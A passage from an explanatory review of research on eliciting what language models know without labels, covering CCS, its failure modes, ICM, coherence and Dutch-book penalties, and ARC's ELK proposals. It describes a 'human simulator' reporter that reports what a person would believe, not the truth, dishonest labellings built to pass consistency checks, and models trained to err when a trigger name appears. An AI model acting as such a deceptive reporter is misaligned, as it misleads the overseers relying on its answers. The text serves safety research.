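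To prove it, let the probe output *p*(*x*⁺) = *h*(*q*) and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*(*q*). The two outputs add up to one, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always zero, so the confidence loss is zero too. Both losses are squares and can't go any lower. The averaged answer is

½[*h*(*q*) + 1 − (1 − *h*(*q*))] = *h*(*q*),

which is the arbitrary feature.

The loss can even favour an irrelevant feature over an honest report of uncertainty, as these outputs for a single question show:

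| Probe | *p*(*x*⁺) | *p*(*x*⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident about an irrelevant feature | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honestly 80% sure of "yes" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The same thing can happen in the vault. If the predictor's state makes it 80% likely that the diamond is safe, a direct translator that reports this probability has a loss of 0.04. A human simulator that imitates someone who is 99% sure after watching the video has a loss of 0.0001. A person's beliefs about a statement and its negation also add up to one, so the consistency loss doesn't distinguish the two reporters, and the confidence loss is lower for whichever is more certain.

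The last row of the table reveals a flaw in the original formula. A probe that always outputs 0.4 does better than one that always outputs 0.5, because the confidence loss rewards outputs near 0 and ignores outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this by taking the minimum over four numbers:

symmetric confidence loss = min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻), 1 − *p*(*x*⁺), 1 − *p*(*x*⁻)}²

Their second theorem uses this version and covers imperfect probes. Given any probe and any target classifier *g*, it constructs a new probe that has the same loss as the old one and gives the answers of *g*. The construction goes question by question. Where the old probe already agrees with *g*, leave its outputs alone. Where it disagrees, replace both outputs by one minus themselves. The consistency loss for that question becomes

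[(1 − *p*(*x*⁺)) − *p*(*x*⁻)]²,

which is the old value, since the expression in the brackets has only changed sign. The symmetric confidence loss stays the same because the replacement merely reorders the four numbers. The averaged answer changes from *p̃* to 1 − *p̃*, so "yes" becomes "no" and the new probe agrees with *g*. (An average of exactly 0.5 would not flip, a case that the published proof overlooks.)

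For example, suppose the old probe outputs 0.9 for a statement and 0.3 for its negation. Its consistency loss is 0.04 and its corrected confidence loss is 0.01. The average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.3 is 0.8, so it answers "yes". The replacement probe outputs 0.1 and 0.7, which gives the same two losses but an average of 0.2, so it answers "no". The theorem needs the correction because, with the original confidence loss, the total would have fallen from 0.13 to 0.05.

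Both theorems show only that certain probes exist. They allow the probe to be any function, whereas CCS uses a single direction in the activations, and most arbitrary ways of sorting questions will not correspond to any such direction. The theorems also don't predict which of the available probes training will find. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this depends on the model, the prompt and the optimisation procedure. Training could still find the probe for truth, but the consistency condition would not be the reason.

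### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

To see which probes training does find, Farquhar and colleagues added competing features to the text. They used the language models Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5 (11 billion) and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS with PCA and k-means, which sorts data into clusters, and trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points.

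One experiment used prompts that asked whether a film review was positive or negative, with "Banana" added to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes on Chinchilla classified the reviews well without the added words, but with them accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" instead. So had many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. Other CCS probes had not, although the only difference between the probes was their random starting point.

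To do this at a low loss, a probe has to detect a combination of word and answer, such as "Banana" with "positive" or "Shed" with "negative". "Banana" appears in both halves of a contrast pair, so a probe that detected only the word would give both halves the same output and violate the consistency condition. Truth also depends on a combination, since an answer is true if the review and the answer are both positive or both negative. Normalisation removes the difference between "positive" and "negative" but leaves these combinations in place.

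A linear probe can detect such a combination only if the language model represents it as a direction. In the discussion under *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Sam Marks explained why he was surprised that models represent many combinations with no apparent use. He thought that rival features like "true according to Alice" might be few enough to manage, but that there would be too many arbitrary combinations. He would feel better about CCS if the combinations turned out not to matter in practice. Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, expected most of them to be represented too weakly to matter. He thought a representation of what Alice believes would be much more useful to a model.

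In the first of two experiments with a character called Alice, the prompt described her as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, then gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes on Chinchilla predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. Stating her opinion once was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and the original T5. The instruction-trained T5 showed a similar effect only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times, and even then only some of the CCS probes showed it.

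A probe that tracks Alice's opinion is closer to the human simulator than one that tracks a random word, because it tracks what somebody thinks. But this does not establish that the probe reads a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it may only detect whether the word for her opinion matches the word in the answer. The prompt also makes her opinion a good predictor of what the speaker will say next, so the probe might have found the model's prediction of how the text continues.

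In the experiment with an implied opinion, the prompt never gave Alice's view of the passage being classified. The task was to choose between two topics for a short passage, and half the passages were about companies. The prompt showed Alice answering correctly about other topics but wrongly about companies, and explained that she dislikes capitalism. On passages about companies, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave the wrong answer that Alice would give, while still doing well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly remained accurate, and the instruction-trained T5 was accurate with or without Alice's opinions. The effect is weaker than in the other experiments, but harder to attribute to matching words.

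The researchers also tested prompts with no added distraction, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They compared a plain prompt with one that told a professor to interpret every question literally and avoid popular myths, and with a third that kept the instructions but left out the professor. For Chinchilla, both sets of instructions improved accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means. Differences between prompts were less systematic for the other models. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge would not depend on such details. A defender could answer that the instructions change what the model computes. Burns and colleagues had said from the start that CCS works only if the model actively evaluates whether the text is true. But someone without labels could not tell which prompt had made the model do this.

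Together, the theorems and these experiments undermine the original argument for CCS. The theorems show that features other than truth can satisfy the consistency requirement, and the experiments show that a probe can learn such a feature when it is easier to find. The experiments do not show that this usually happens on ordinary prompts, where the probes often performed well.

### How much work the consistency loss does

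Farquhar and colleagues also compared the individual predictions of CCS and PCA. In every case, the two methods agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. The researchers concluded that the consistency condition probably contributes little, since PCA does not use it.

That last step is too quick, because PCA on contrast pairs contains a consistency condition of its own. EleutherAI, a research group that worked on a successor to CCS, showed this with a standard identity. If *A* and *B* are the positions of *x*⁺ and *x*⁻ along some direction, then

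Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*).

PCA finds the direction that makes the left side largest, so it favours directions along which the activations vary a lot and the two halves of a pair move in opposite directions. Favouring high variance resembles the confidence loss, and favouring opposite movement resembles the consistency loss. CCS and PCA may agree because they select for much the same properties.

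Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, separated the two losses more directly. They used the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama-2-7b and chose five datasets on which CCS did well. Average accuracy ranged from 81% to 100% with the confidence loss alone, but fell to between 60% and 70% with the consistency loss alone.

Their explanation starts from the fact that a direction can look consistent merely because nothing varies along it. If all the activations lie close to zero, every output is close to 0.5 and each pair adds up to about one. The confidence loss was meant to rule out probes that always output 0.5, but Schouten and Bloem ruled those out in other ways and found that accuracy did not recover. They argue that the confidence loss mainly pulls the probe towards directions of high variance. This helps when truth is prominent, but it also helps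 explain the banana and shed results.

### Replies and repairs

One defence of CCS is that only a few features will satisfy the loss, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this view to Burns and reject it, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and each of these sets of beliefs will satisfy the same consistency conditions as the model's own knowledge. They expected stricter conditions to remove trivial distractions such as "Banana" but not simulated beliefs. Nobody has counted these features, so the disagreement over their number is unresolved. Even with a short list, researchers would still face the ELK problem of identifying which feature represents the model's own knowledge.

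Most repairs had narrower aims. Bashkansky and colleagues (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used statements joined by "and" to decide which side is true without labels. Joining a true statement and a false one with "and" always gives a false statement, so the side on which the combined statements fall must be the false one. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) proposed a different loss, based on the midpoint of each pair and the displacement between its two halves.

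Another hidden dependence on labels was harder to remove. Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets so that the two possible answers were correct equally often. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* showed that CCS can fail without this balance, which can't be checked for questions that nobody can answer.

EleutherAI's successor to CCS added a requirement that paraphrases of a statement receive similar scores, and an optional term for labelled examples. The group tested it on language models it had trained to answer truthfully when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. It trained the probes on Alice's easy questions, then tested whether they could identify the correct answers to Bob's hard ones. This is much closer to the original problem than an ordinary accuracy test, because the model's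 output is wrong and the training questions are easier than the test questions.

The gains were small. EleutherAI measured the chance that a probe would score a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, where guessing gives 0.5. With a uniform prompt format, the best settings averaged 0.648 over all layers, compared with 0.63 for a simple method that uses labels to take the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, and 0.611 for PCA on contrast pairs. The best settings gave no weight to negation consistency, and including it made results worse across all layers. These results call for caution because the probes read activations at a position that the models' fine-tuning had not covered. EleutherAI described the empirical side of the project as largely unsuccessful.

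Schouten and Bloem made consistency relative by looking for directions along which the sum φ̃(*x*⁺) + φ̃(*x*⁻) varies little compared with the activations themselves. This turns the search into an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation that needs no random starting point and returns a ranked list of directions, each with a score for how well it fits. Accuracy roughly matched that of CCS where CCS was reliable. Where CCS was unreliable, the scores tended to show several competing directions.

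They found a clear example in COPA, a dataset of questions about which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a third. CCS usually did little better than chance on it. The top direction separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones. The second predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly above the best CCS probe at 68%. The ranked list makes this kind of mistake easier to notice, but the researchers found out what the top direction meant by reading examples, and they needed labels to measure the second direction's accuracy. Schouten and Bloem also describe Cluster-Norm, a 2024 method that groups similar activations and normalises each group separately. It improved accuracy in various settings by suppressing unwanted contrasts.

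### A tool for finding contrasts

By 2025, interest in contrast pairs had outlasted support for the claim that CCS finds what a model knows. Farquhar and colleagues had allowed that the pairs might remain useful for studying how models work. Shah likes them too, but would almost always use them with labels. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes CCS as a less supervised kind of probing that still needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases. This limits the use of CCS for ELK, where the difficult cases are the ones people cannot construct or recognise.

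In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) use the method as a diagnostic. They pair harmful statements about social groups with safe ones, add "Yes" and "No" to each, and train a CCS probe on the resulting four texts. They then measure how well the probe separates harmful from safe statements, and how often its scores amount to accepting or rejecting both statements in a pair. As a control, they replace "not" with a meaningless string. This worsened the scores in models whose representations had separated the statements well, which suggests that the probe was responding to the negation and not just to an extra word.

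CCS's ability to find features other than truth matters less for this purpose, because the researchers choose the contrast and check the result against it. Meanwhile, work on finding true answers without labels has moved towards comparing answers to many questions at once, as in Internal Coherence Maximization, which researchers stress-tested in 2026.

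## Searching for the most coherent set of answers

CCS checks each question separately, whereas Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) looks for the best set of answers to many questions together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, 2025) introduced ICM to fine-tune a pretrained language model (one that has only learned to predict text) on labels it produces itself. They accepted Farquhar and colleagues' finding that many prominent features satisfy simple logical conditions, so they added a second requirement that the model must be able to predict each answer from all the others.

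### Scoring and searching

Suppose the model has to label each of many claims true or false. For a set *D* of claims *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ, ICM computes

predictability(*D*) = Σᵢ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

contradictions(*D*) = number of pairs of labels that cannot both be right

U(*D*) = α × predictability(*D*) − contradictions(*D*).

For each claim, ICM puts the other labelled claims into the model's prompt as examples and takes the probability the model gives to the claim's label. The sum over all claims is high when the labels all follow a single rule that the model can infer from the examples. The weight α starts at 50.

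Predictability alone has a trivial solution, which is to label everything "true", because a model that sees only "true" in its examples will predict "true". The logical constraints rule this out. In GSM8K, a dataset of school maths problems, two solutions that reach different answers cannot both be correct. In Alpaca, a dataset of paired replies to users' requests, two replies cannot each be better than the other.

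Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the corresponding two claims about hacking a program's tests and writing correct code. The constraints require one true claim in each pair, which leaves four labellings. In two of these, the more harmless options are honesty and hacking the tests, or lying and writing correct code, so no single idea of harmlessness predicts both labels. The other two are equally uniform. In one, honesty and correct code are more harmless, and in the other, lying and hacking the tests are. Only the model's understanding of the word "harmless" favours the first.

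A thousand claims have 2^1000 possible labellings, so ICM can only approximate the best one. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight, then repeatedly picks a claim, preferring unlabelled ones that are logically related to those already in the set, and gives it the label to which the model assigns the higher probability. If the new label contradicts another, ICM tries every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keeps the pair with the highest score. It accepts the result if U has risen. If U has fallen by Δ, it still accepts with probability exp(−Δ/*T*), where *T* shrinks as the search goes on. Accepting some falls makes the search less likely to get stuck on an early mistake. ICM can also return to claims it has already labelled. On TruthfulQA, starting from entirely wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately.

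### How the labels compare with human ones

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on ICM's labels and compared them with models trained on correct labels or crowdworkers' labels. They also ran CCS on three of the tasks, choosing the layer and direction that gave the best accuracy.

| Task | ICM | Correct labels | Crowdworkers' labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (is the solution right?) | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 67.0% |
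| TruthfulQA (is the answer true?) | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 63.0% |
| Alpaca (which reply is better?) | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Blog posts (which author is a man?) | 79.7% | 80.5% | – | – |

The last task comes closest to ELK because people are bad at it. Five annotators guessed the author's gender with about 60% accuracy, so ICM did not simply reproduce what people would have said. On the other tasks, a well-informed person could have given the correct answers, and a human simulator imitating that person would have scored just as well. In Alpaca's test set, for example, the answers that count as correct are the majority view of four people.

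The researchers then trained a chat assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They used a variant of ICM that can handle long texts to label which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on these labels to score replies, then used it to train the assistant for 250,000 episodes. When a stronger reward model scored the results, on average this assistant matched one trained in the same way on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It scored higher for chat and safety and lower for maths and code. When Wen and colleagues tested the two Claude 4 Sonnet reward models directly, the one trained on human labels was better on average.

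They also designed a task they expected ICM to fail. The model had to judge which of two poems was better, without being told that the "better" poem was the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing. It can only find concepts that are already salient to the model, meaning those the model readily uses to explain the labels. Wen and colleagues therefore still want people to check that the model interprets a task as intended.

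In another test, they added random errors to correct labels until the labels were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models prompted with these labels did worse than models prompted with ICM's, probably because ICM's mistakes fit the model's idea of the task. This supports the view that the search finds a real concept in the model. It is less reassuring for ELK, because "what a person would believe" is also a real concept that the search could find.

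### What simpler methods recover

Wen and colleagues considered mutual predictability the most important part of ICM. Later work cast doubt on this. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, measured how far simpler methods could close the gap between a model's performance with no examples and its performance with many correct ones. Examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap, apparently because they show the model what kind of task it faces. A method called consistent bootstrapping closed 83–100%. It uses the model's answers from one round as examples in the next and removes contradictions in between, without computing mutual predictability. Bootstrapping may still increase mutual predictability indirectly, because the model takes earlier labels into account when choosing each new one. In the discussion under ICM's announcement,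 also titled *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, a researcher who supervised follow-up work wrote that it had made him more sceptical that mutual predictability explained ICM's performance.

The TruthfulQA result has a separate problem, which is that its constraints came from the answer key. Any two answers to a question had to receive the same label if the key gave them the same label. For a question about the largest European city that does not host a national government, this rule put London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg in one group. They cannot all be right, so a model can infer from the grouping that they are all wrong. Nobody could supply such a constraint in a real ELK problem.

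Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with its official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Someone with the correct answers could stop at the peak, but ICM is meant for cases where nobody has them. When they increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by roughly ten percentage points. The unsupervised methods they tested gained less, mostly nothing, and some dropped to near chance.

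### Coherence as closeness to the pretrained model

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work at all. Let π be a complete set of answers *a*₁, *a*₂, … to the questions *s*₁, *s*₂, …. They define its coherence as

χ(π) = Σₙ log₂ P(*a*ₙ | *s*ₙ, the answers before *a*ₙ).

If the model's probabilities obey the chain rule, this is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole set of answers, and the order of the questions does not matter. ICM's score instead conditions each answer on all the others, including later ones.

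In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% divide equally between mustard and something else for burgers and, independently, between ketchup and something else for fries. Mayonnaise is the least popular choice for each food, at 30% against 35% for each alternative. But mayonnaise on both has a joint probability of 0.3, while each of the four combinations without mayonnaise has 0.175, and nobody puts mayonnaise on just one. A search for the most coherent pair of answers therefore selects mayonnaise for both foods, although answering each question separately would not.

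The negative of χ is also the number of bits needed to write down the answers using the model's predictions as a code. Maximising coherence is thus a form of regularization, with the pretrained model deciding which answers are simple. Given *N* labelled examples, Qiu and colleagues choose the answers that maximise

training accuracy − √{[−2 log₂ P(π) + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)] / 2*N*},

where P(π) is the prior probability of the answers and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. They prove that a certain lower bound on accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution that generates the correct answers. Among the priors available in practice, they argue, the closest is a pretrained model.

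The theorem applies only when δ is very small, so it concerns protection against rare bad outcomes, and Qiu and colleagues stress that a better lower bound need not mean better typical performance. The theorem also assumes labelled examples. They conjecture, with only a heuristic argument, that coherence alone is enough when the unlabelled questions are about as numerous as the relevant examples the model has already learned from. If the questions have little to do with those examples, as in ELK, the loss of accuracy can be arbitrarily large.

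In the theorem, accuracy means the rate of agreement with answers drawn from the distribution that the prior approximates. For a language model, that distribution is largely what people write. The guarantee therefore favours the answers that writers share, even when those answers are mistaken.

In a small experiment, a one-billion-parameter model repeatedly re-answered 100 GSM8K questions in light of the other answers. Its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The runs' peak accuracies averaged 45.9%, and the peak typically came about halfway through. When the search used only the current answers, the model sometimes settled on a narrow set of coherent but poor answers, so the researchers mixed in its original predictions.

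### Penalising beliefs that guarantee a loss

Coherence can also be a condition on probabilities. If somebody's stated probabilities do not fit together, a bettor who treats them as prices can profit whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the largest profit a bettor can guarantee:

profit = max over stakes *b* of [min over outcomes of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)].

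Here *p*ᵢ is the stated probability of event *i*, *M*ᵢ is 1 if the event happens in that outcome and 0 otherwise, and the absolute values of the stakes sum to at most one. In one forecast, a model put the probability of a small fall in a share price at 0.4000, of a small rise at 0.3833, and of one or the other at 0.8167. The first two probabilities sum to only 0.7833, so a bettor who buys the bets on the fall and the rise and sells the bet on either, staking one third on each, makes about 0.011 in every case.

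Across 15 language models, the average profit ranged from 0.002 to 0.199. More coherent models were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster can be perfectly coherent while being certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, made the bettor's profit a training penalty. For a claim φ, the two main terms were

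|p(φ) + p(not φ) − 1| / 2 and |p(φ in one format) − p(φ in another)| / 2,

where the formats were a question in Russian and one in English. In the first experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on a factual task with or without the penalty. The penalty cut the median profit from bets on a claim and its negation from 0.331 to 0.003. However, two of the four runs became coherent by losing track of the truth. Dragonevskiy found two ways this could happen. The model could give every claim a probability of 0.5, or it could give extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the facts.

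A second experiment added an "anchor", which penalised wrong probabilities for claims in the bets that were known to be true or false. Eight of ten runs then met the stability criterion, with a median profit of 0.0015 and factual accuracy of 84.8%, against 83.2% for the control runs. The anchor alone did not reduce disagreement between the two formats, so the betting penalty had an effect of its own. At seven billion parameters, one of four runs still collapsed with the original settings.

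The anchor serves the same purpose as the answer loss in ARC's scheme, because it covers claims that people can check. On other claims, any consistent set of beliefs incurs no penalty. Dragonevskiy acknowledges that logical bets cannot exploit a "coherent flat-earther".

One of his theorems concerns text by authors who disagree. Suppose one author asserts a claim and another, who writes just as much, denies it in a different style. A perfect predictor of their text might give the claim a probability of 0.7 in the first style and 0.3 in the second. A bettor who sells at 0.7 and buys at 0.3 gains 0.4 whether or not the claim is true, and more training text of the same kind would not change this. Penalizing the difference between the two probabilities makes the model give the same answer in both styles. The penalty does not depend on whose answer that is, so a reporter that always simulates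 the same person avoids it.

### When another feature is more prominent than truth

Most of ICM's benchmarks favoured it because truth, or something close to it, was the most salient way to divide the answers. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets where this condition and two other convenient ones fail. Instead of ICM, they used bootstrapping, which had given similar accuracy with much less compute. They compared bootstrapping with CCS, PCA, prompts containing no examples or randomly labelled ones, and a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers in the hope that it would generalise to harder questions. They also used prompts and probes with access to the correct labels to show what was achievable.

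The first datasets include a feature that a method could mistake for the truth. In a version of GSM8K, the model had to choose the correct one of two solutions after reading an answer attributed to a professor, which matched one of them at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When one solution had odd punctuation instead, most stayed within five points of their original accuracy, and when it used an unusual tense, most stayed within two. The researchers attribute the difference to a professor's opinion being more salient to the model than punctuation or grammar.

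The LIAR dataset contains political statements labelled for both factual correctness and political stance, which are uncorrelated. With prompts about stance, every method produced labels that matched stance better than correctness. With prompts about correctness, the labels from every method except ensembles of PCA probes still matched stance better. Results were similar on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. With prompts about whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better. Clear instructions therefore often failed to direct a method towards the less salient feature.

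The second challenge was imbalance, since people looking for rare misconduct may have almost no examples of it. Canavan and colleagues imitated this with sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. They measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that used them exceeded 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion one. But imbalance did not always hurt. On GSM8K, CCS and PCA did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, which surprised the researchers, and much worse when every one was right.

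For the third challenge, they mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and undecided about the politics. They measured the share of the variation in a method's scores that came from differences among the maths answers, which is 50% if the method treats both kinds of claim alike and near 100% for a good method. Every method without correct labels scored below 60%. A shorter account of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), adds that bootstrapping ended up marking all politically liberal answers as correct, while some other methods had only learned to tell maths from politics.

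They hoped it would help to combine unsupervised methods with labelled easy questions, or to combine many probes in case one of them tracked the truth. Some versions added the CCS loss to a supervised loss on the number comparisons. Others took 128 or 256 random or PCA probes and weighted them by how much they agreed with one another or by how well they did on the easy questions. These methods sometimes helped, but nothing worked reliably across all three challenges. The PCA ensembles, for example, helped on LIAR but failed on Civil Comments. Cluster-Norm, the repair that normalises groups of activations separately, made no appreciable difference to the professor problem.

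Canavan and colleagues concede that some of the datasets are unrealistic, especially the mixture of maths and politics, and that they tested no methods that fine-tune the model. They worry most that failures in real use would go unnoticed, because without correct answers to compare against, a confident set of labels that follows politics looks just like one that follows the facts.

### Are people's beliefs as coherent as the truth?

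Suppose a language model has to label the claim "the diamond is in the vault" as true or false for many forecast videos. One possible labelling matches the truth, and another matches what a person would believe. A person who thinks the diamond is safe also denies that it is gone, so both labellings satisfy the kind of constraint that ICM uses. ICM therefore has to choose between them based on predictability.

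As a simplification, suppose the model assumes that one of two labellers produced all the labels, with a 99% probability that it was an ordinary viewer and a 1% probability that it was somebody who knows what happened. The two labellers disagree about every video, and the model can predict either of them perfectly. By Qiu and colleagues' definition, the viewer's labels are more coherent by log₂(0.99/0.01), or 6.6 bits. The two sets of labels get the same ICM score, because the other labels always identify the labeller and each label then has a probability of one. But ICM would probably still find the viewer's labels first, because the model's early guesses are based on few labels and so follow the more probable labeller.

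When predictions are imperfect, the number of questions affects the result. If the model predicts the viewer's labels with 95% confidence and the true ones with 90%, the viewer's labels score log₂(0.95/0.90), or 0.078 bits, higher on every video. Over 1,000 videos this adds up to 78 bits, far more than the initial 6.6. If the two confidences are swapped, the true labels score about 71 bits higher overall. A coherence search should therefore find the truth when the model can predict true answers from one another more confidently than it can predict people's beliefs.

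That may often be true, because people are uncertain and disagree, and some of their mistakes are haphazard, while each factual question has one answer. The blog posts are an encouraging case, though nothing in the prompt drew attention to the annotators' guesses. It looks less likely in the vault. Human text contains many statements of what people believe on seeing a video, but none by a writer who knew about tampering that nobody could detect. ARC's predictor also forecasts videos, not sentences, so it provides no measure of which English answers belong together. A search like ICM would have to get that measure from a language model, along with a prior learned from people.

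Qiu and colleagues are more optimistic. They had GPT-5 write both honest solutions and wrong but convincing ones to groups of related maths problems. A much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it saw each solution alone. When it saw related solutions together, the honest ones gained more probability than the deceptive ones. The researchers argue that a liar has to avoid true statements that would expose the lie, and that being plausible across many related contexts amounts to being truthful. This argument is reasonable for invented errors, but a human simulator doesn't have to invent anything, because it reports beliefs that people have already made consistent with each other.

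The simulator reports tampering and a safe diamond together too rarely, which is one of the statistical traces ARC's correlation check is designed to detect. ICM's constraints compare only two labels at a time, so they cannot detect a pattern in how often answers occur together. Adding a constraint on those frequencies could lead the search to select a dishonest labelling adjusted to satisfy it, like the reporter ARC constructed to cancel the correlations.

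## Penalising reliance on what the predictor computes late

A consistency penalty compares a reporter's answers with each other, so it does not discourage dishonest answers that are as consistent as honest ones. Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising a reporter based on which of the predictor's variables it uses. The predictor computes the predicted video last, because further computation would serve no purpose once the forecast is finished. ARC calls variables computed late downstream and those computed early upstream. The human simulator relies on the video, the most downstream variable, while the direct translator relies on the variables for the diamond, which the predictor computes in order to predict the video.

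### Answering before the video is complete

Suppose a robber takes the diamond and puts up a screen that shows it still on its pedestal. Long after the robber has left, the screen rips and the video reveals the theft. Because people can tell what happened by the end, this case can be part of the training distribution, and both reporters have to answer that the diamond is gone. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond. The simulator can answer only after the predictor has also computed that the screen rips, because its answer depends on whether the person will ever find out.

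Let *C*(*t*) be the cost of computing everything the predictor represents up to time *t*. Let *r* be the cost of translating the result into human terms and *h* the cost of simulating a person's inference. For a question about time *T*,

translator's cost = *C*(*T*) + *r*

simulator's cost = *C*(end) + *h*.

The translator has the lower penalty if *r* − *h* < *C*(end) − *C*(*T*).

This improves on the plain penalty for computing time, which compared only *r* with *h*. A large enough predictor made *r* greater than *h*, so the simulator received the lower penalty. Here, a larger predictor also increases the penalty for waiting for the video. Suppose a Game of Life predictor runs a grid of a billion cells for 100 steps, and the question is about a pattern of a million cells at step 30. The translator needs about a million operations to check the pattern. The simulator needs about 70 billion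 operations to run the grid for another 70 steps before it can begin to work out what a person would think.

The advantage is smaller for events near the end of the video, where there is little left to compute. It also depends on whether later footage can change the person's mind. If a person would reach a firm conclusion from the first ten minutes, a simulator could save time by computing only those ten minutes. The training data therefore needs cases like the ripped screen, in which someone who stopped watching early would get the answer wrong.

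### Giving the reporter the noise instead of the state

The most direct way to implement the penalty is to let the reporter select which of the predictor's variables to read, then penalise it for all the computation the predictor used to produce them. In a neural network, this resembles attaching a branch that answers questions to every layer and preferring the branches attached to the earliest layers. This connects the penalty with later experiments on the layers of language models.

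If the penalty covered only the predictor's computation, though, the reporter could evade almost all of it by reading only the inputs and recomputing everything itself, including the video. So ARC also penalises the reporter's own computation. ARC calculates the penalty separately for each question, and training pushes the reporter to minimise its average total penalty.

ARC's pseudocode replaces the two charges with one. It uses the fact that a random sample can be split into a fixed calculation and some random numbers, the noise. Suppose the predictor gives a 30% chance that a guard is at the door. One can draw a number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and put the guard at the door if the number is below −0.52, which happens 30% of the time. A predictor that samples its variables one after another can treat each of them like this:

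*z*ₖ = *f*ₖ(first part of the video, actions, *z*₁, …, *z*ₖ₋₁, εₖ).

Here *z*ₖ is the *k*th variable and εₖ is its random number. Anyone who has the inputs and all the random numbers can reconstruct the whole state, but only by calculating the variables.

Training then goes as follows:

1. Sample a state for a training case and keep the noise ε that produced it.
2. Give the reporter the question, the noise, the first part of the video and the actions, but not the state itself.
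3. Let the reporter compute whatever parts of the state it needs, and answer.
4. Add λ times the reporter's total computing time to its answer loss.

The reporter no longer needs a separate penalty for reading late variables, because it has to compute the earlier ones first. ARC's sample code measures the reporter's running time with a clock. In practice one would calculate it from the reporter's architecture and the input, which gives gradient descent a quantity it can optimise. The reporter's parameters must also control how long it runs, or the penalty could not change its running time.

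ARC's sketch does not address one difficulty. During training, the method samples states that fit the complete video, because the person who labelled the case watched all of it. But the reporter must not receive the second part of the video, because the human simulator would then get the input that takes the most computation without having to compute it. The noise must therefore be the random numbers that would have led the predictor to the same state from only the first part of the video and the actions. If the predictor samples its variables one at a time, one can compute these numbers in the same order.

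### Stopping once the person's belief is predictable

When a reporter is penalised for every further variable it uses, it does best to compute the state gradually and stop when more computation would improve its answer too little to justify the added penalty. It may also help to search for an argument that the answer is already clear. The argument could come from a rough simulation that takes little computation and is only sometimes confident enough to be useful. In a very large predictor, even a small chance of skipping the rest of the computation can justify a long search.

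An honest reporter says the diamond is safe only when it has found good reason to think so. Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a reporter that says this as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that the person will believe it is. The second condition gives it another chance to stop early.

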